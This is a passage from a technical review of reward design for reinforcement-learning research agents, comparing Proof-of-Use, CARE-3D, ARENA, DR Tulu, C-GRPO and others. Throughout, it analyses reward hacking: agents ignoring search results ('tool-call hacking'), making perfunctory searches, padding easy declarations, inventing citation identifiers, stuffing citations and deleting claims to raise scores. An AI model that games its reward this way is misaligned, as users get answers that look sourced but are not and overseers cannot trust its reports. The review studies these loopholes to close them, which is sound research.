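Restricting an agent's tools doesn't stop it from ignoring what it reads, and an agent that ignores its search results may make exactly the same calls as one that relies on them. A reward term for evidence use therefore has to measure whether the agent relied on the results. Published training experiments have used the agent's own judgement of each passage, the effect of the evidence on the probability of the right answer, and a comparison with passages that annotators marked as relevant.

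### Tool-call hacking in a research agent

Ma and colleagues use "tool-call hacking" to mean earning reward with calls whose results the agent ignores, and they apply the term only to retrieval tools. A wrong number or an error message usually reveals when an agent has misused a calculator, but an agent can ignore a retrieved passage and still write a fluent next step.

Ma and colleagues' main example is DeepResearcher, a web research agent trained on format and correctness. They retrained it with the same tools as their own agent, one more than it originally had, and call the result DeepResearcher+. It sent 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the page browser, so it mostly read search snippets. Snippets may have been enough for many questions, though the low browser use looks suspicious. On 2WikiMultihopQA (2Wiki), a set of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia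 articles, DeepResearcher+ scored slightly higher than the original.

In a more direct test, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a tool response with the single word "content". In the step shown in the paper, DeepResearcher claimed to have found the information and moved on to its next check, while the Proof-of-Use agent called the response unhelpful and tried another tool. They say this contrast holds across queries but don't report how often.

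### How Proof-of-Use scores a rollout

Proof-of-Use uses the identifier lookup to score each of the agent's declarations about a tool response as +1 or −1, then averages these scores into a citation score. A second term tests whether the declaration depends on the text.

For this test, the trainer picks one step with a valid declaration and records q, the probability the agent gave to "yes, helpful". If the agent declared "yes", the trainer replaces the cited passages with text on an unrelated topic and measures the new probability q′. The sensitivity reward is q − q′, so an agent whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3 earns 0.6. If the agent declared "no", the trainer replaces one of the returned passages with one that a language model wrote to look relevant. The reward is q′ − q, because the probability of "yes" should rise.

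Two further scores concern the final answer. A judge model estimates how well the cited passages support it, from 0 to 1, and a rollout without any valid citation gets zero. A judge model also scores the answer's correctness against the reference. The answer reward mixes the two:

R_a = m × support + (1 − m) × correctness

m = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(τ − c)))

Here c is a running average of the agent's correctness during training, τ is a threshold and κ sets how sharply m changes around τ. When the agent is usually wrong, m is close to 1 and support counts most. As the agent improves, m falls and the reward shifts towards correctness. The total reward is the unweighted average of the citation score, the sensitivity reward and R_a, or −1 if the rollout's format is invalid.

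Suppose the agent answers the perfume question in four steps. Its declarations in steps two and three are valid, but in step four it cites an identifier that no tool returned. The citation score is (1 + 1 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. The sensitivity test gives 0.6, as above. The judge finds 75% support, and the answer is correct. With illustrative values of κ = 10 and τ = 0.5, and an average correctness of 0.3 early in training, m is 0.88. R_a is then 0.88 × 0.75 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.78, and the total is (0.33 + 0.6 + 0.78) / 3 = 0.57.

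The table compares this rollout with two others, early in training (c = 0.3) and late (c = 0.7, so m = 0.12). It counts sensitivity as zero when there is no step to test.

| Rollout | Citation | Sensitivity | Support | Correctness | Total, early | Total, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researched and correct | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Same steps, but a wrong answer | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
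| Correct from memory, no tool call | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

Even late in training, the researched wrong answer outscores the correct guess. The three parts of the reward have equal weights, but the citation score and the sensitivity reward run from −1 to 1, while the answer reward runs from 0 to 1, so correctness can never change the total by more than a third. Lucy's gate, by contrast, gives a wrong answer no reward for good research. In practice, correctness probably matters more than it appears to from the formula, because once every rollout in a group has valid declarations, they all receive the same citation score, which then no longer affects the GRPO comparison.

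### What the Proof-of-Use results support

Ma and colleagues tested on 512 questions from each of the larger datasets, including 2Wiki and HotpotQA, whose questions also need facts from several articles. F1 measures word overlap with the reference answer, and the judge columns give a judge model's score. Search-R1 searched a local corpus, while all the other agents had web access.

| Agent | HotpotQA, F1 | HotpotQA, judge | 2Wiki, F1 | 2Wiki, judge |
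|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 (base model) | 55.9 | 63.0 | 44.6 | 47.9 |
| DeepResearcher | 52.8 | 64.3 | 59.7 | 66.6 |
| DeepResearcher+ | 50.3 | 61.7 | 61.2 | 67.4 |
| Proof-of-Use, before reinforcement learning | 42.2 | 45.5 | 37.6 | 41.9 |
| Proof-of-Use | 54.9 | 67.2 | 68.3 | 78.0 |

Proof-of-Use clearly leads on 2Wiki. On HotpotQA, its F1 is one point below Search-R1's, a difference too small to mean much with 512 questions. Its F1 is also lower than the original DeepResearcher's on two datasets outside its training data, TriviaQA (77.6 against 78.4) and Bamboogle (69.5 against 71.0), but it scores higher on both when a judge model grades the answers. The agent was trained on a judge model's correctness scores, which may partly explain why its advantage is larger under that measure.

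Ma and colleagues also tested the agents on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, with a biomedical search tool that was new to them. Adding an irrelevant tool lowered DeepResearcher's score from 38.9 to 31.8 and Proof-of-Use's from 45.6 to 43.9. Proof-of-Use had trained with more tools, so practice in choosing among them could partly explain why its score fell less.

Proof-of-Use and DeepResearcher+ use the same tools, but only Proof-of-Use starts from supervised fine-tuning on expert rollouts that GPT-5 wrote. Fine-tuning alone performs poorly, as the table shows, so reinforcement learning matters. But to measure how much the evidence terms contribute, we would need a control with the same fine-tuning and a reward for format and correctness only.

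The ablations don't fill this gap, because Ma and colleagues report them as training curves without final test scores. Without the support score, training became unstable and often collapsed. With a fixed equal mix of support and correctness, the agent learned more slowly and levelled off lower. The curves show less clearly how much the sensitivity reward contributes. Ma and colleagues point to a run that tested two steps per rollout instead of one, which trained more steadily and finished higher. But testing two steps also makes the reward less noisy, which alone could help.

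The sensitivity reward also doesn't fully test whether the agent uses evidence properly. A fall in the probability of "yes" shows that the declaration depends on the text, but the agent could still write its answer from memory. The trainer doesn't rerun the rest of the rollout after the swap, so the test doesn't show whether the answer would change. An agent that only checks whether a passage is on topic would pass, because the replacement is about something else entirely. Such an agent could overlook a wrong birthplace in a passage about Britney Spears. When the agent has declared "no", the test rewards it for accepting plausible text that may be false.

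The test can also penalise honest behaviour. If two passages state the same fact and the agent cites one, the other remains after the swap, so the agent has good reason to stay confident. The support score ties the final answer more closely to the evidence, but an agent can get a high support score by answering from memory and then finding a passage that agrees. A stronger test would change the relevant fact in the passage and check whether the answer changes with it.

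### Measuring whether the evidence helps

*CARE-3D* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of that kind, although its reward measures something else. The agent answers questions about a three-dimensional scan of a room from a given viewpoint, such as which object is at two o'clock. It makes a single call to one of four tools, which respectively return a ranked list of matching objects, their coordinates, their direction and distance from the viewer, and a cropped image.

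The reward compares how probable the model finds the *reference* answer with and without the evidence:

gain = mean log-probability with the evidence − mean log-probability with a placeholder

The mean is over the tokens of the reference answer. If each token has a probability of 0.6 with the evidence and 0.2 without it, the gain is log(0.6 / 0.2) = 1.10. Hu and colleagues standardise the gains within each GRPO group, map them to between 0 and 1 with a logistic function, and weight the result by 0.2. Evidence one standard deviation above the group mean scores 0.73 and evidence one below scores 0.27, a difference of 0.09 in the total reward. One step on the judge's five-point scale for the answer is worth 0.3 during most of training, so the evidence term matters mostly between rollouts with equally good answers.

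Standardising the gains spreads the scores out even when the underlying differences are tiny, so small fluctuations in the gain still separate the rollouts when all the tools return equally useful evidence. The gain rewards the agent for requesting useful evidence but doesn't measure whether the agent uses it in its answer, because Hu and colleagues deliberately leave the agent's reasoning out of the calculation. The agent has to learn to use the evidence through the answer reward.

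A tool call that the program can't parse or execute sets the entire reward to −1. For most of training, a wrong answer in the right format earns about 0.9, and a fully correct one earns about 1.2 more. A broken call therefore lowers the reward by more than a wrong answer does.

The published ablation includes the control that Proof-of-Use lacks. All versions start from the same supervised model, which has 4 billion parameters. MSQA tests how well the agent answers questions about a scene from a given viewpoint. The strict score on Beacon3D, another 3D benchmark, counts an object only if the agent answers every question about it correctly.

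| Training | MSQA | Beacon3D, strict |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 58.1 | 21.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, answer and format | 62.6 | 22.9 |
| … plus the evidence term | 63.2 | 25.4 |
| … plus forced tool coverage, no evidence term | 64.7 | 23.7 |
| … plus both | 65.7 | 25.7 |

The evidence term alone adds 0.6 points on MSQA and 2.5 on the strict measure, but it lowers the MSQA score from 76.0 to 71.9 on questions about whether something exists. Forced tool coverage, which involves no reward, helps more on MSQA. The trainer samples six rollouts normally and two more with the tools the agent has used least, so that GRPO can compare them.

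The choice of what to compare the evidence with can apparently ruin a policy, even when the reward term has a weight of only 0.2. When Hu and colleagues used another tool's output instead of a placeholder, the MSQA score fell to 21.2, well below the supervised starting point. They say that masking works best because it removes only the evidence and keeps everything else the same, but this doesn't explain such a severe drop.

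The reward was much less sensitive to which model judged the answers. Replacing the default, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, with Qwen3-4B or GPT-5.6 Luna changed the final scores by at most 0.7 points. This suggests that the choice of judge matters little when the task is to compare a short answer with a reference, but the experiment did not test judges on deciding whether a passage supports a claim.

To test evidence use, Hu and colleagues edited the tool's output so that the correct answer changed. The supervised model's accuracy fell from 49.7% to 43.4%, while the final CARE-3D agent's fell only from 56.8% to 55.9%, so the trained agent usually followed the edited evidence to the new answer. This is better evidence of grounding than a change in a "helpful" token because it concerns the answer itself. But the comparison omits the model trained on answer and format alone, so we can't tell whether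 the evidence term produced the improvement or ordinary reinforcement learning would have done so anyway.

### Rewarding the right choice of passages

If a dataset marks the passages that contain the answer, the reward can check the agent's selection directly. Ren, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Effective and Transparent RAG*, used such labels to train a system called ARENA. The dataset supplies 10 to 20 paragraphs, so ARENA does no searching. It lists the relevant paragraphs, writes an analysis and gives a short answer.

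A rollout earns 1 point for correct format and 1 for an exact match with the reference answer. Its list of passages earns 1 if it fully matches the labels, 0.5 if it overlaps with them and 0 otherwise. A rollout with full marks on all three gets a bonus of 10, for a total of 13.

The bonus can make training discourage a correct answer because its list of sources is incomplete. For example, a group might contain four well-formed rollouts: a right answer with all the right passages, a right answer with some of them, a wrong answer with all of them, and a wrong answer with none. Without the bonus they score 3, 2.5, 2 and 1, and the second has an advantage of +0.51. The bonus raises the first score to 13 and leaves the others unchanged, so the second rollout's advantage falls to −0.44. Training then discourages it almost as strongly as the wrong answer with all the right passages (−0.54). The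 bonus works much like a gate that requires every condition at once, although the partial scores still matter in groups where no rollout earns it.

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, ARENA reached 62.8% exact match on HotpotQA, 66.0% on 2Wiki and 40.0% on MuSiQue, which has questions with up to four reasoning steps. The same model trained only on format and accuracy rewards reached 53.4%, 62.0% and 33.2%. ARENA also uses a different output layout and a different formula for the penalty on drifting from the reference model, so these gains can't be attributed to the passage reward alone. Ren and colleagues tested a version with the standard drift penalty, but their main ablation did not remove individual reward terms.

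ARENA's reward has no term that checks the reasoning between the passages and the answer. In one of the paper's examples, ARENA was asked for the party of the Kansas secretary of commerce and housing under the state's 42nd governor. It picked the right two passages and correctly answered "Republican". One passage explicitly identifies the man as a former Republican mayor, but ARENA reasoned that he must have been a Republican because a Democratic governor appointed him, which doesn't follow. This rollout would still earn all 13 points.

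Relying on labels for relevant passages also limits where the method works. An agent on the open web may find a good source that no annotator saw, and a reward based on fixed labels would count it as irrelevant. Long reports raise further problems because they contain many citations, each of which has to support its own claim.

### Validity and the choice of tool

Tool-use terms have a more modest purpose than evidence terms. They train the agent to make calls that work and avoid unnecessary ones. Their details still matter, because an agent that learns to earn easy reward by calling tools is close to tool-call hacking.

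Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, trained agents on 20 simulated services, such as a bank, a calendar and a file system, with 343 tools in total. The services keep their state, so a transfer changes the balance for the next call. The validity score is an average over all calls. Each call gets one third of a point if the tool exists, one third if the required parameters are present and have the right types, and one third if it runs without an error.

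Partial credit is useful in GRPO when the agent is still bad at calling tools. If every rollout in a group contains a broken call and receives −1, as in CARE-3D, the group provides no training signal. A graded score would still give a higher reward to a rollout that got the tool name right. In pilot runs, Abdelaziz and colleagues found that validity approached its maximum well before the agent reliably chose the right tools. Once validity is near its maximum, the validity term contributes little because most rollouts get the same score.

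They therefore added a term for tool choice, the share of the agent's calls whose tool name appears in the reference solution. Removing it lowered performance by about nine points in aggregate over three benchmarks. An agent that calls one correct tool five times gets a full score on this term, even if four of the calls were unnecessary or the task also required a second tool that it never used. Other terms have to catch both problems. CARE-3D instead handles tool choice through forced coverage, which ensures that each group contains enough variety for the answers to show which tools help, without rewarding any particular tool.

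### The cost of a call

A coverage term gives credit for each step of the reference solution that the agent completes. Used alone, it invites extra calls. Another call may match a missing step and can't undo a match that the agent already has. Abdelaziz and colleagues observe that training on such recall-based rewards makes agents verbose, and they add a penalty once the agent exceeds a budget:

penalty = a × max(0, n − B) / B

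Here n is the number of calls the agent made, a sets the strength of the penalty, and B is the call budget, which is 1.5 times the number of calls in the reference solution, rounded up. If the reference solution uses four calls, the budget is six, and an agent that makes nine calls is three over and loses 0.5a. If the reference solution uses one call, the budget is two, and an agent that makes three calls is only one over but also loses 0.5a.

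If coverage and the penalty have equal weight and a = 1, then on the four-call task completing a missing step is worth 1/4 and a call beyond the budget is penalised by 1/6. The agent therefore gains from such a call only if the call has more than a two-in-three chance of completing a missing step. Within the budget, any chance is enough. Abdelaziz and colleagues report that removing the adaptive budget also lowers aggregate performance by about nine points. But the budget depends on a known reference solution, and for an open-ended search nobody knows in advance how many queries a good researcher would need.

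Wang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *VIDEOGYM*, avoid this by charging for the length of the rollout relative to a fixed limit. Their agent answers multiple-choice questions about long videos. It can search transcripts, a graph of people and events, or stored images, and it can also inspect a stretch of the video again. A correct answer earns

R = 1 + 0.3 × evidence − 0.2 × (1 if the agent never searched) − 0.3 × cost

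while a wrong answer earns only the negative cost. The evidence score is the share of searches whose results match the content of the correct option, according to a fixed rule. The cost combines the number of turns (weight 0.2), running out of turns (0.4), blocked actions (0.2) and retries after malformed output (0.2). With a limit of ten turns, and assuming that the agent makes no mistakes of form, the rewards are:

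| Rollout | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, no search | 0.79 |
| Correct, one search with no match | 0.99 |
| Correct, one search with a match | 1.29 |
| Correct, one search with a match and one without | 1.13 |
| Wrong, one search | −0.01 |

The explicit penalty for each turn is only 0.006 (0.3 × 0.2 / 10). Adding one search without a match to one with a match halves the evidence score, which lowers the reward by 0.15, or 25 times the turn penalty. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to stop as soon as a search finds the answer, even if a second source would have been a useful check.

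The penalty for answering without a search is also easy to avoid. An agent that already knows the answer can run any query, ignore the result and gain 0.19. Ma and colleagues call this tool-call hacking. A matching search adds another 0.3, so the agent still has a reason to search well. In a check of 160 held-out questions, two agents trained with this reward gave correct answers without sufficient evidence on only about 2% of them. Because both agents were trained with the penalty, the check can't show how often an agent trained without it would have done so.

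Proof-of-Use does not directly penalise tool calls. If a search is useless and the agent honestly declares "no", the declaration counts as valid and earns +1. In the four-step rollout scored above, two such searches before the final step would raise the citation score from 0.33 to 0.6. Because the score is an average over steps, an agent can reduce the effect of an earlier mistake by adding easy successes. Only the ten-step limit restricts this.

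Lucy's reward for making more page visits than searches has the opposite problem and is too harsh. If searches outnumber page visits, Dao and colleagues set the ratio term to −0.5, which becomes −1.5 after its weight of 3 is applied. Even with full marks on the other terms, the expression inside the logarithm is then only about 0.0015, and a correct answer earns about −6.5. A slightly lower mark on another term makes the expression negative, so the logarithm is undefined. The training code presumably handles such cases somehow, but the printed formula would severely penalise an agent for finding the right answer in its search results without opening a page. Lucy scores 78.3% on SimpleQA, below the 80.7% and 83.2% of two larger models from the same developers. Dao and colleagues don't report results without the ratio term.

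They report that the agent learned to skip its reasoning before simple reading steps, and attribute this to the reward term for short reasoning. That term is negligible as printed, but it could still have an effect when all the rollouts in a group would otherwise earn the same reward, because GRPO's normalisation magnifies tiny differences.

### Rewarding complete research without checking the answer

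A designer can also leave the answer out of the reward. In *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, Li, Hu and Wang (2025) split the agent into a planner, which makes the tool calls, and a separate model that writes the answer, and trained only the planner. A judge model rates the planner's calls several times as complete or incomplete, and the reward is the share of "complete" ratings. Repeated calls and tool errors reduce the reward, and an invalid format sets it to −1.

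They reward completeness rather than correctness because most questions in their industrial data have no verified answer, so a reward for correctness would also rely on a judge. They compared both kinds of verdict with human labels on 925 rollouts. Verdicts on completeness agreed with the labels in 74.6% of cases, compared with 65.3% for verdicts on the final answer.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, the planner reached 82.7% completeness on the ordinary industrial questions, compared with 69.6% for an agent trained end to end on judged answers. The planner was trained to maximise completeness, as scored by a larger model, so a large gain on that measure is unsurprising. ChineseSimpleQA, a factual benchmark, provides a more independent test. On 855 of its questions, the planner's answers matched the reference 51.6% of the time, against 45.2% for the end-to-end agent. Li and colleagues had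 removed the questions that two much larger models could answer without tools. Both of these agents were trained with PPO. When the planner was trained with GRPO instead, it scored 47.4%, which is 4.2 points below the PPO planner and only 2.2 points above the end-to-end agent.

The experiment shows that rewarding the search process can improve answers when there are no reliable answers to train on. It doesn't show that this works better than rewarding correctness when reference answers exist. Rewarding completeness also doesn't ensure that the evidence is used, because a separate model writes the answer and the planner would get the same reward if that model used nothing the planner had found.

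### The case for rewarding correctness alone

The strongest evidence for a simple reward comes from the control groups in these experiments. In CARE-3D, rewarding only answer and format produced 4.5 points of the full method's 7.6-point gain on MSQA. In the ARENA experiments, the same kind of reward raised exact match on 2Wiki from 33.4% to 62.0%, and the method's other additions brought only four more points. The simple reward accounted for a smaller share of the gain on HotpotQA (5.0 of 14.4 points) and MuSiQue (8.0 of 14.8). Search-R1, which lacks even a format term, narrowly beat Proof-of-Use on HotpotQA's F1 with access to fewer sources.

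Simple measures of correctness also worked well as rewards. When Ren and colleagues replaced exact match in ARENA's reward, HotpotQA accuracy fell from 62.8% to 60.0% with F1 and 61.2% with a GPT-4o judge. The version trained on exact match also did best when GPT-4o judged the final answers, so its advantage didn't come only from being trained and tested on the same measure.

Defenders of the simple reward can also point to the loopholes above. The bonus for a valid declaration encourages padding, the penalty for not searching encourages perfunctory searches, and a ratio of visits to searches can make the total reward for a correct answer negative. A reward for correctness alone avoids these particular faults and needs no weights. Each additional term adds at least one number that the designer must choose, often without an ablation to guide the choice.

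Better training questions may achieve much of what an evidence term is meant to achieve, because an agent that can't answer from memory has to use its tools to get any reward. In the VideoGym experiments, reinforcement learning with the full composite reward raised average accuracy from 57.9% to 60.4%. Accuracy rose to 64.8% when the reward stayed the same but the training questions included more of the types the agent found difficult and some harder variants. A designer with limited time might reasonably work on the questions first.

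But these comparisons mostly count correct answers, including lucky guesses, which is what the simple reward trains for. Grounding matters even when benchmark accuracy is the same if users need to check an answer against its sources, or if the facts have changed since the model was trained. Beacon3D's strict measure gives some support for this. The evidence term added little to ordinary accuracy on MSQA but raised the share of Beacon3D objects about which the agent got everything right.

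Researchers could fill the remaining gap with a fairly simple experiment. They would train two agents from the same starting point with the same tools, rewarding one for correctness alone and adding an evidence term to the other's reward. They would then edit the facts in the retrieved passages and count how often each agent's answer changes to match. Hu and colleagues had both agents and the edited evidence, but reported this test only for the supervised model and the full method. Until someone runs the full comparison, rewarding correctness alone is a sensible default where reliable reference answers exist and the questions can't be answered from memory. The case for an evidence term is stronger where guessing is easy or where the sources matter as much as the answer.

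## Training experiments that reward valid citations and penalise fabricated ones

Unlike a short factual answer, a research report usually has no reference answer for a trainer to check it against, and it may make dozens of claims that each need a source. Several research groups have therefore added a citation score to the reward.

### Existence, support and coverage

A citation score can test for existence (the cited source is among those the tools returned), support (the source backs the claim) and coverage (every claim that needs a source has one). An agent that cites the same real page after every sentence can pass on existence and coverage while failing on support. An agent that writes one well-sourced sentence and ten unsourced ones can pass on existence and support while failing on coverage. An agent that copies sentences from its search results and cites the pages they came from passes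 all three tests, but its report is of little use.

A lookup is enough to check that a cited source exists, but checking support and coverage requires a judge model. To check coverage, the judge has to decide which claims need a source.

### DR Tulu's citation reward, step by step

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to write long research reports, using a reward that included all three checks. The main reward is a rubric score, which a judge model assigns by comparing the report with a list of criteria for that question. Auxiliary terms cover format, searching and citations.

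The citation term takes four steps:

1. Extract the claims from the answer, with the source identifiers the agent attached to each.
2. Look up the identifiers. The validity score is the share of distinct identifiers that match a snippet the tools returned, or zero if the answer cites nothing.
3. Ask a judge model for two scores per claim. Recall, r, is 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support from the cited snippets. Precision, p, is 1 if the snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if not. A claim without a citation gets p = 1, and r = 1 only if it needs no source. The claim's F1 is 2rp / (r + p), or zero if both scores are zero.
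4. Combine the results: citation reward = 0.6 × mean F1 + 0.4 × validity.

The names are slightly misleading. Recall covers both support and coverage, while precision asks only for relevance.

Suppose an agent writes five claims about the perfume Curious, some of them made up for this example:

| Claim | Citation | r | p | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britney Spears launched it | Real, full support | 1 | 1 | 1 |
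| She was born in McComb | Real, full support | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It contains magnolia and sold well | Real, supports only the magnolia | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| It won an industry award | Invented identifier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It outsold every rival that year | None, but needs one | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For the fourth row, we assume that the judge receives empty text for the invented identifier and gives it zero on both scores. The mean F1 is 2.67 / 5 = 0.53. Three of the four identifiers exist, so validity is 0.75, and the reward is 0.6 × 0.53 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.62.

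The next table shows how the reward changes if the agent edits this answer.

| Edit | Mean F1 | Validity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Drop the invented identifier but keep the claim | 0.53 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Swap it for a real snippet that doesn't support the claim | 0.53 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Find full support for the last two claims | 0.93 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Delete the last two claims | 0.89 | 1 | 0.93 |
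| Add five statements that need no source | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The penalty for the invented identifier is 0.10 here only because the answer has so few citations. On SQAv2, a benchmark of questions about scientific literature, the finished agent averaged 35.8 citations per answer. If each had a different identifier, inventing one would lower the reward by only about 0.01 more than leaving the claim uncited. The penalty for a single fabrication therefore shrinks as reports get longer and include more citations.

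Deleting the two weak claims earns almost as much as finding sources for them, and takes no searching. Deletion is right for a false claim but not for one that is true, important and hard to source. The reward is the same in both cases because the agent decides how many claims go into the average. Adding harmless filler also raises the average.

The reward also does not penalise citation stuffing within a single claim. The judge evaluates all the snippets cited for a claim as one text, so adding an irrelevant snippet lowers neither score as long as the judge still rates the whole text relevant.

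### What protects the reward, and whether it helped

The rubric score offsets some of these incentives, because an agent that deletes an important claim may fail a criterion. On SQAv2, the share of rubric criteria met rose from 81.4% to 92.4% during reinforcement learning, so the agent evidently didn't improve its citations by leaving out much content.

Shao and colleagues also let the rubric change during training. At each step, GPT-4.1 compares the rollouts for a question and writes new criteria, including negative ones that penalise bad behaviour. They give copying retrieved text to raise citation precision as an example of what a negative criterion can suppress, but their demonstration concerns irrelevant Python code in some rollouts, which negative criteria made rarer in a test run on a single question. The trainer discards a new criterion if every rollout gets the same score on it.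 It would therefore discard a criterion against copying if all the rollouts for a question copied their sources, although GRPO couldn't have learned from identical scores anyway.

Training raised citation precision on SQAv2 from 65.3% to 90.5% and recall from 51.6% to 71.6%. Gemini-2.5-Flash judged this test, while GPT-4.1-mini was the judge during training, so the agent did more than learn the training judge's preferences.

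It is less clear that the citation term caused the improvement. Shao and colleagues continued training from a checkpoint at step 650 to step 1,300, both with and without the term. The average over four benchmarks was 60.6 with the term and 61.2 without it. On SQAv2, where citation precision and recall account for half the score, the results were 86.4 with the term and 86.7 without it.

However, both runs started from an agent that had already trained with the citation term for 650 steps. In the main run, Shao and colleagues switched the term off at that point because it had stopped helping and its many judge calls slowed training. They switched it back on from step 3,350 to step 4,000 because citation performance had dropped. The agent apparently kept its citation habits for a while without the term and then began to lose them. We can't tell from this how well it would have cited if it had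 never trained on the term.

The size of the judge mattered little. When Qwen3-8B, the model from which DR Tulu started, replaced both GPT models in training, the SQAv2 score after 1,000 steps was 85.3 instead of 85.8. How strictly the judge defines support may matter more. In a separate test on genetic diseases, the judge was instructed to accept a source with only a title available if the title suggested relevance. In one published answer, the agent claims that variant catalogues emphasise the need for functional studies, but the title of the page it cites, "Total 90 pathogenic variants reported for Spinocerebellar ataxia type 6", contains nothing to suggest this.

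### The price of a citation next to the price of content

In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) used the same types of term with fixed weights of 0.5 for the rubric, 0.2 for format, 0.2 for citation quality and 0.1 for searching. They gathered the evidence before writing the questions. A language model split a broad topic into smaller and smaller sub-questions and kept those for which it found supporting documents. It then wrote the research question and the rubric criteria from the resulting tree, so every factual criterion has supporting documents.

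Because the list of criteria is fixed, an agent can't improve its rubric score by leaving things out. But the weights now determine how it trades content against citations. Suppose the citation term worked exactly as in DR Tulu. Deleting the two weak perfume claims would raise that term by 0.31, which adds 0.06 to the total reward. If each claim met one of ten equally weighted criteria, deleting both would also subtract 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so the agent would get a higher reward by keeping them unsupported. It would delete them only if they mattered little to the rubric. That is sensible for minor details, but for a report's central claims it means the agent gains more from stating the expected content than from sourcing it.

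The resulting 8-billion-parameter agent performed about as well as DR Tulu but used roughly a thirteenth of the computing time for reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues attribute this efficiency to the better match between questions and criteria, not to the citation term.

### Paying for citations only when the answer is right

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses difficult questions with short, checkable answers. An agent can sometimes answer such a question correctly by following a few of its clues and guessing the rest. To discourage this shortcut, the paper's Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR) check how many of the clues the agent has established.

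Before training, a language model splits each question into single facts with placeholders for the unknown names. For instance, a question might ask for the birthplace of the singer who launched a perfume containing Louisiana magnolia. This gives three facts: the perfume contains Louisiana magnolia, the singer launched the perfume, and the singer was born in the city. A fact counts only if it passes three tests:

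- The final response names every unknown in the fact.
- The pages cited in the response support the fact with those names filled in.
- Other supported facts connect it to the answer.

The last test stops the agent from getting credit for unrelated facts. If it finds a perfume containing Louisiana magnolia but no evidence that the singer launched it, the magnolia fact has no link to the city and gets no credit. The rubric score is the share of facts that pass.

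Zhang and colleagues then apply a gate, in a method they call C-GRPO. With o = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = 0.7 × o + 0.3 × o × (rubric score / highest rubric score in the group)

For example, a group might contain a correct answer with 8 of 10 facts established, a correct answer with 4, a wrong answer with 6 and a wrong answer with none. The rewards are 1, 0.85, 0 and 0, and the advantages are 1.15, 0.83, −0.99 and −0.99. Training still encourages the shortcut, the correct answer with 4 facts, but less strongly than the one with 8. The rubric matters much more when every rollout is correct. If two rollouts earn 1 and two earn 0.85, GRPO scales the small difference up to advantages of +1 and −1, so training discourages the shortcuts as strongly as it would discourage wrong answers in a group that was half right and half wrong.

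Zhang and colleagues compared this with GRPO that rewarded only correctness, starting both from the same supervised checkpoint. The table gives the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on four search benchmarks, with a context limit of 128,000 tokens at test time.

| Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 20.5 | 24.7 | 54.3 | 50.8 |
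| Correctness alone | 18.9 | 26.1 | 52.0 | 51.1 |
| C-GRPO | 24.8 | 33.3 | 57.7 | 56.3 |

Agents trained with C-GRPO score 6.0 points higher on average than those rewarded for correctness alone, and 8.0 points higher with a 4-billion-parameter model. At the 64,000-token limit used in training, the gaps shrink to 2.6 and 5.1 points. Rewarding correctness alone improved the larger model within that limit, but with more tokens its average score was no better than the supervised model's. Agents rewarded for correctness alone made fewer and fewer tool calls as training went on, while those trained with C-GRPO made more after an initial fall. Zhang and colleagues conclude that rewarding correctness alone taught the agents to stop before they had checked every clue. This is stronger evidence for a citation term than the DR Tulu ablation, because the control agents were never trained with the term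 and the experiment measures answer accuracy.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the gate and gave the rubric score to wrong answers as well, the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 17.5% to 13.3% on BrowseComp and from 50.2% to 40.8% on GAIA, below its supervised starting point on both. They explain that early in training many rollouts run out of space and receive zero reward. In a group with two such rollouts and two wrong answers, one with 8 of 10 facts established and the other with 4, the better-researched wrong answer would receive 0.3 without the gate. Its advantage would be +1.51, so training would reinforce it. Proof-of-Use also rewards well-researched wrong answers and still trained a capable agent, so doing this doesn't always cause such damage.

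They also found that the agents exploited a weaker version of the rubric. Without the connection test, the agents learned to satisfy isolated facts with names unrelated to the answer, and BrowseComp accuracy fell to 15.1%. The scoring program reads at most 20 cited pages to prevent citation stuffing. The finished agent wasn't stuffing, as it cited only 4.3 pages on average in one analysis. But the judge checks each fact against all the cited pages together, so a fact can pass even if the agent attaches the wrong page to it. The agent gains nothing by leaving out a difficult fact, because the list of facts comes from the question.

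Zhang and colleagues checked the judge by hand on 10 rollouts. Its verdicts matched the human ones on 95.1% of 164 facts, which means it made about eight errors. The rollouts came from the supervised model, before reinforcement learning could have taught an agent to exploit the judge's mistakes. A second check on rollouts from the end of training would have been more informative.

Even the finished agent established only 5.2 of 10.1 facts per question in that analysis, compared with 4.5 for the supervised model and 4.0 for the one trained on correctness. The method is also hard to apply to open-ended reports, where the question doesn't list what the answer must establish.

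### A penalty for bad citations

The rewards in DR Tulu and C-GRPO give a bad citation a low score but never a negative one. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) uses an explicit penalty. Its models answer questions from a fixed set of documents, without searching. A statement that contains a correct answer earns 0.5. It earns another 0.5 if its citation supports it and loses 0.5 if the citation is wrong. An entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, checks the citations.

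A correct statement with a bad citation therefore earns nothing, the same as a wrong statement. If a correct statement without a citation keeps its 0.5, as the printed formula seems to allow, then adding a citation raises the expected reward only when the citation is more than 50% likely to be right, whereas without the penalty any chance of being right would raise it.

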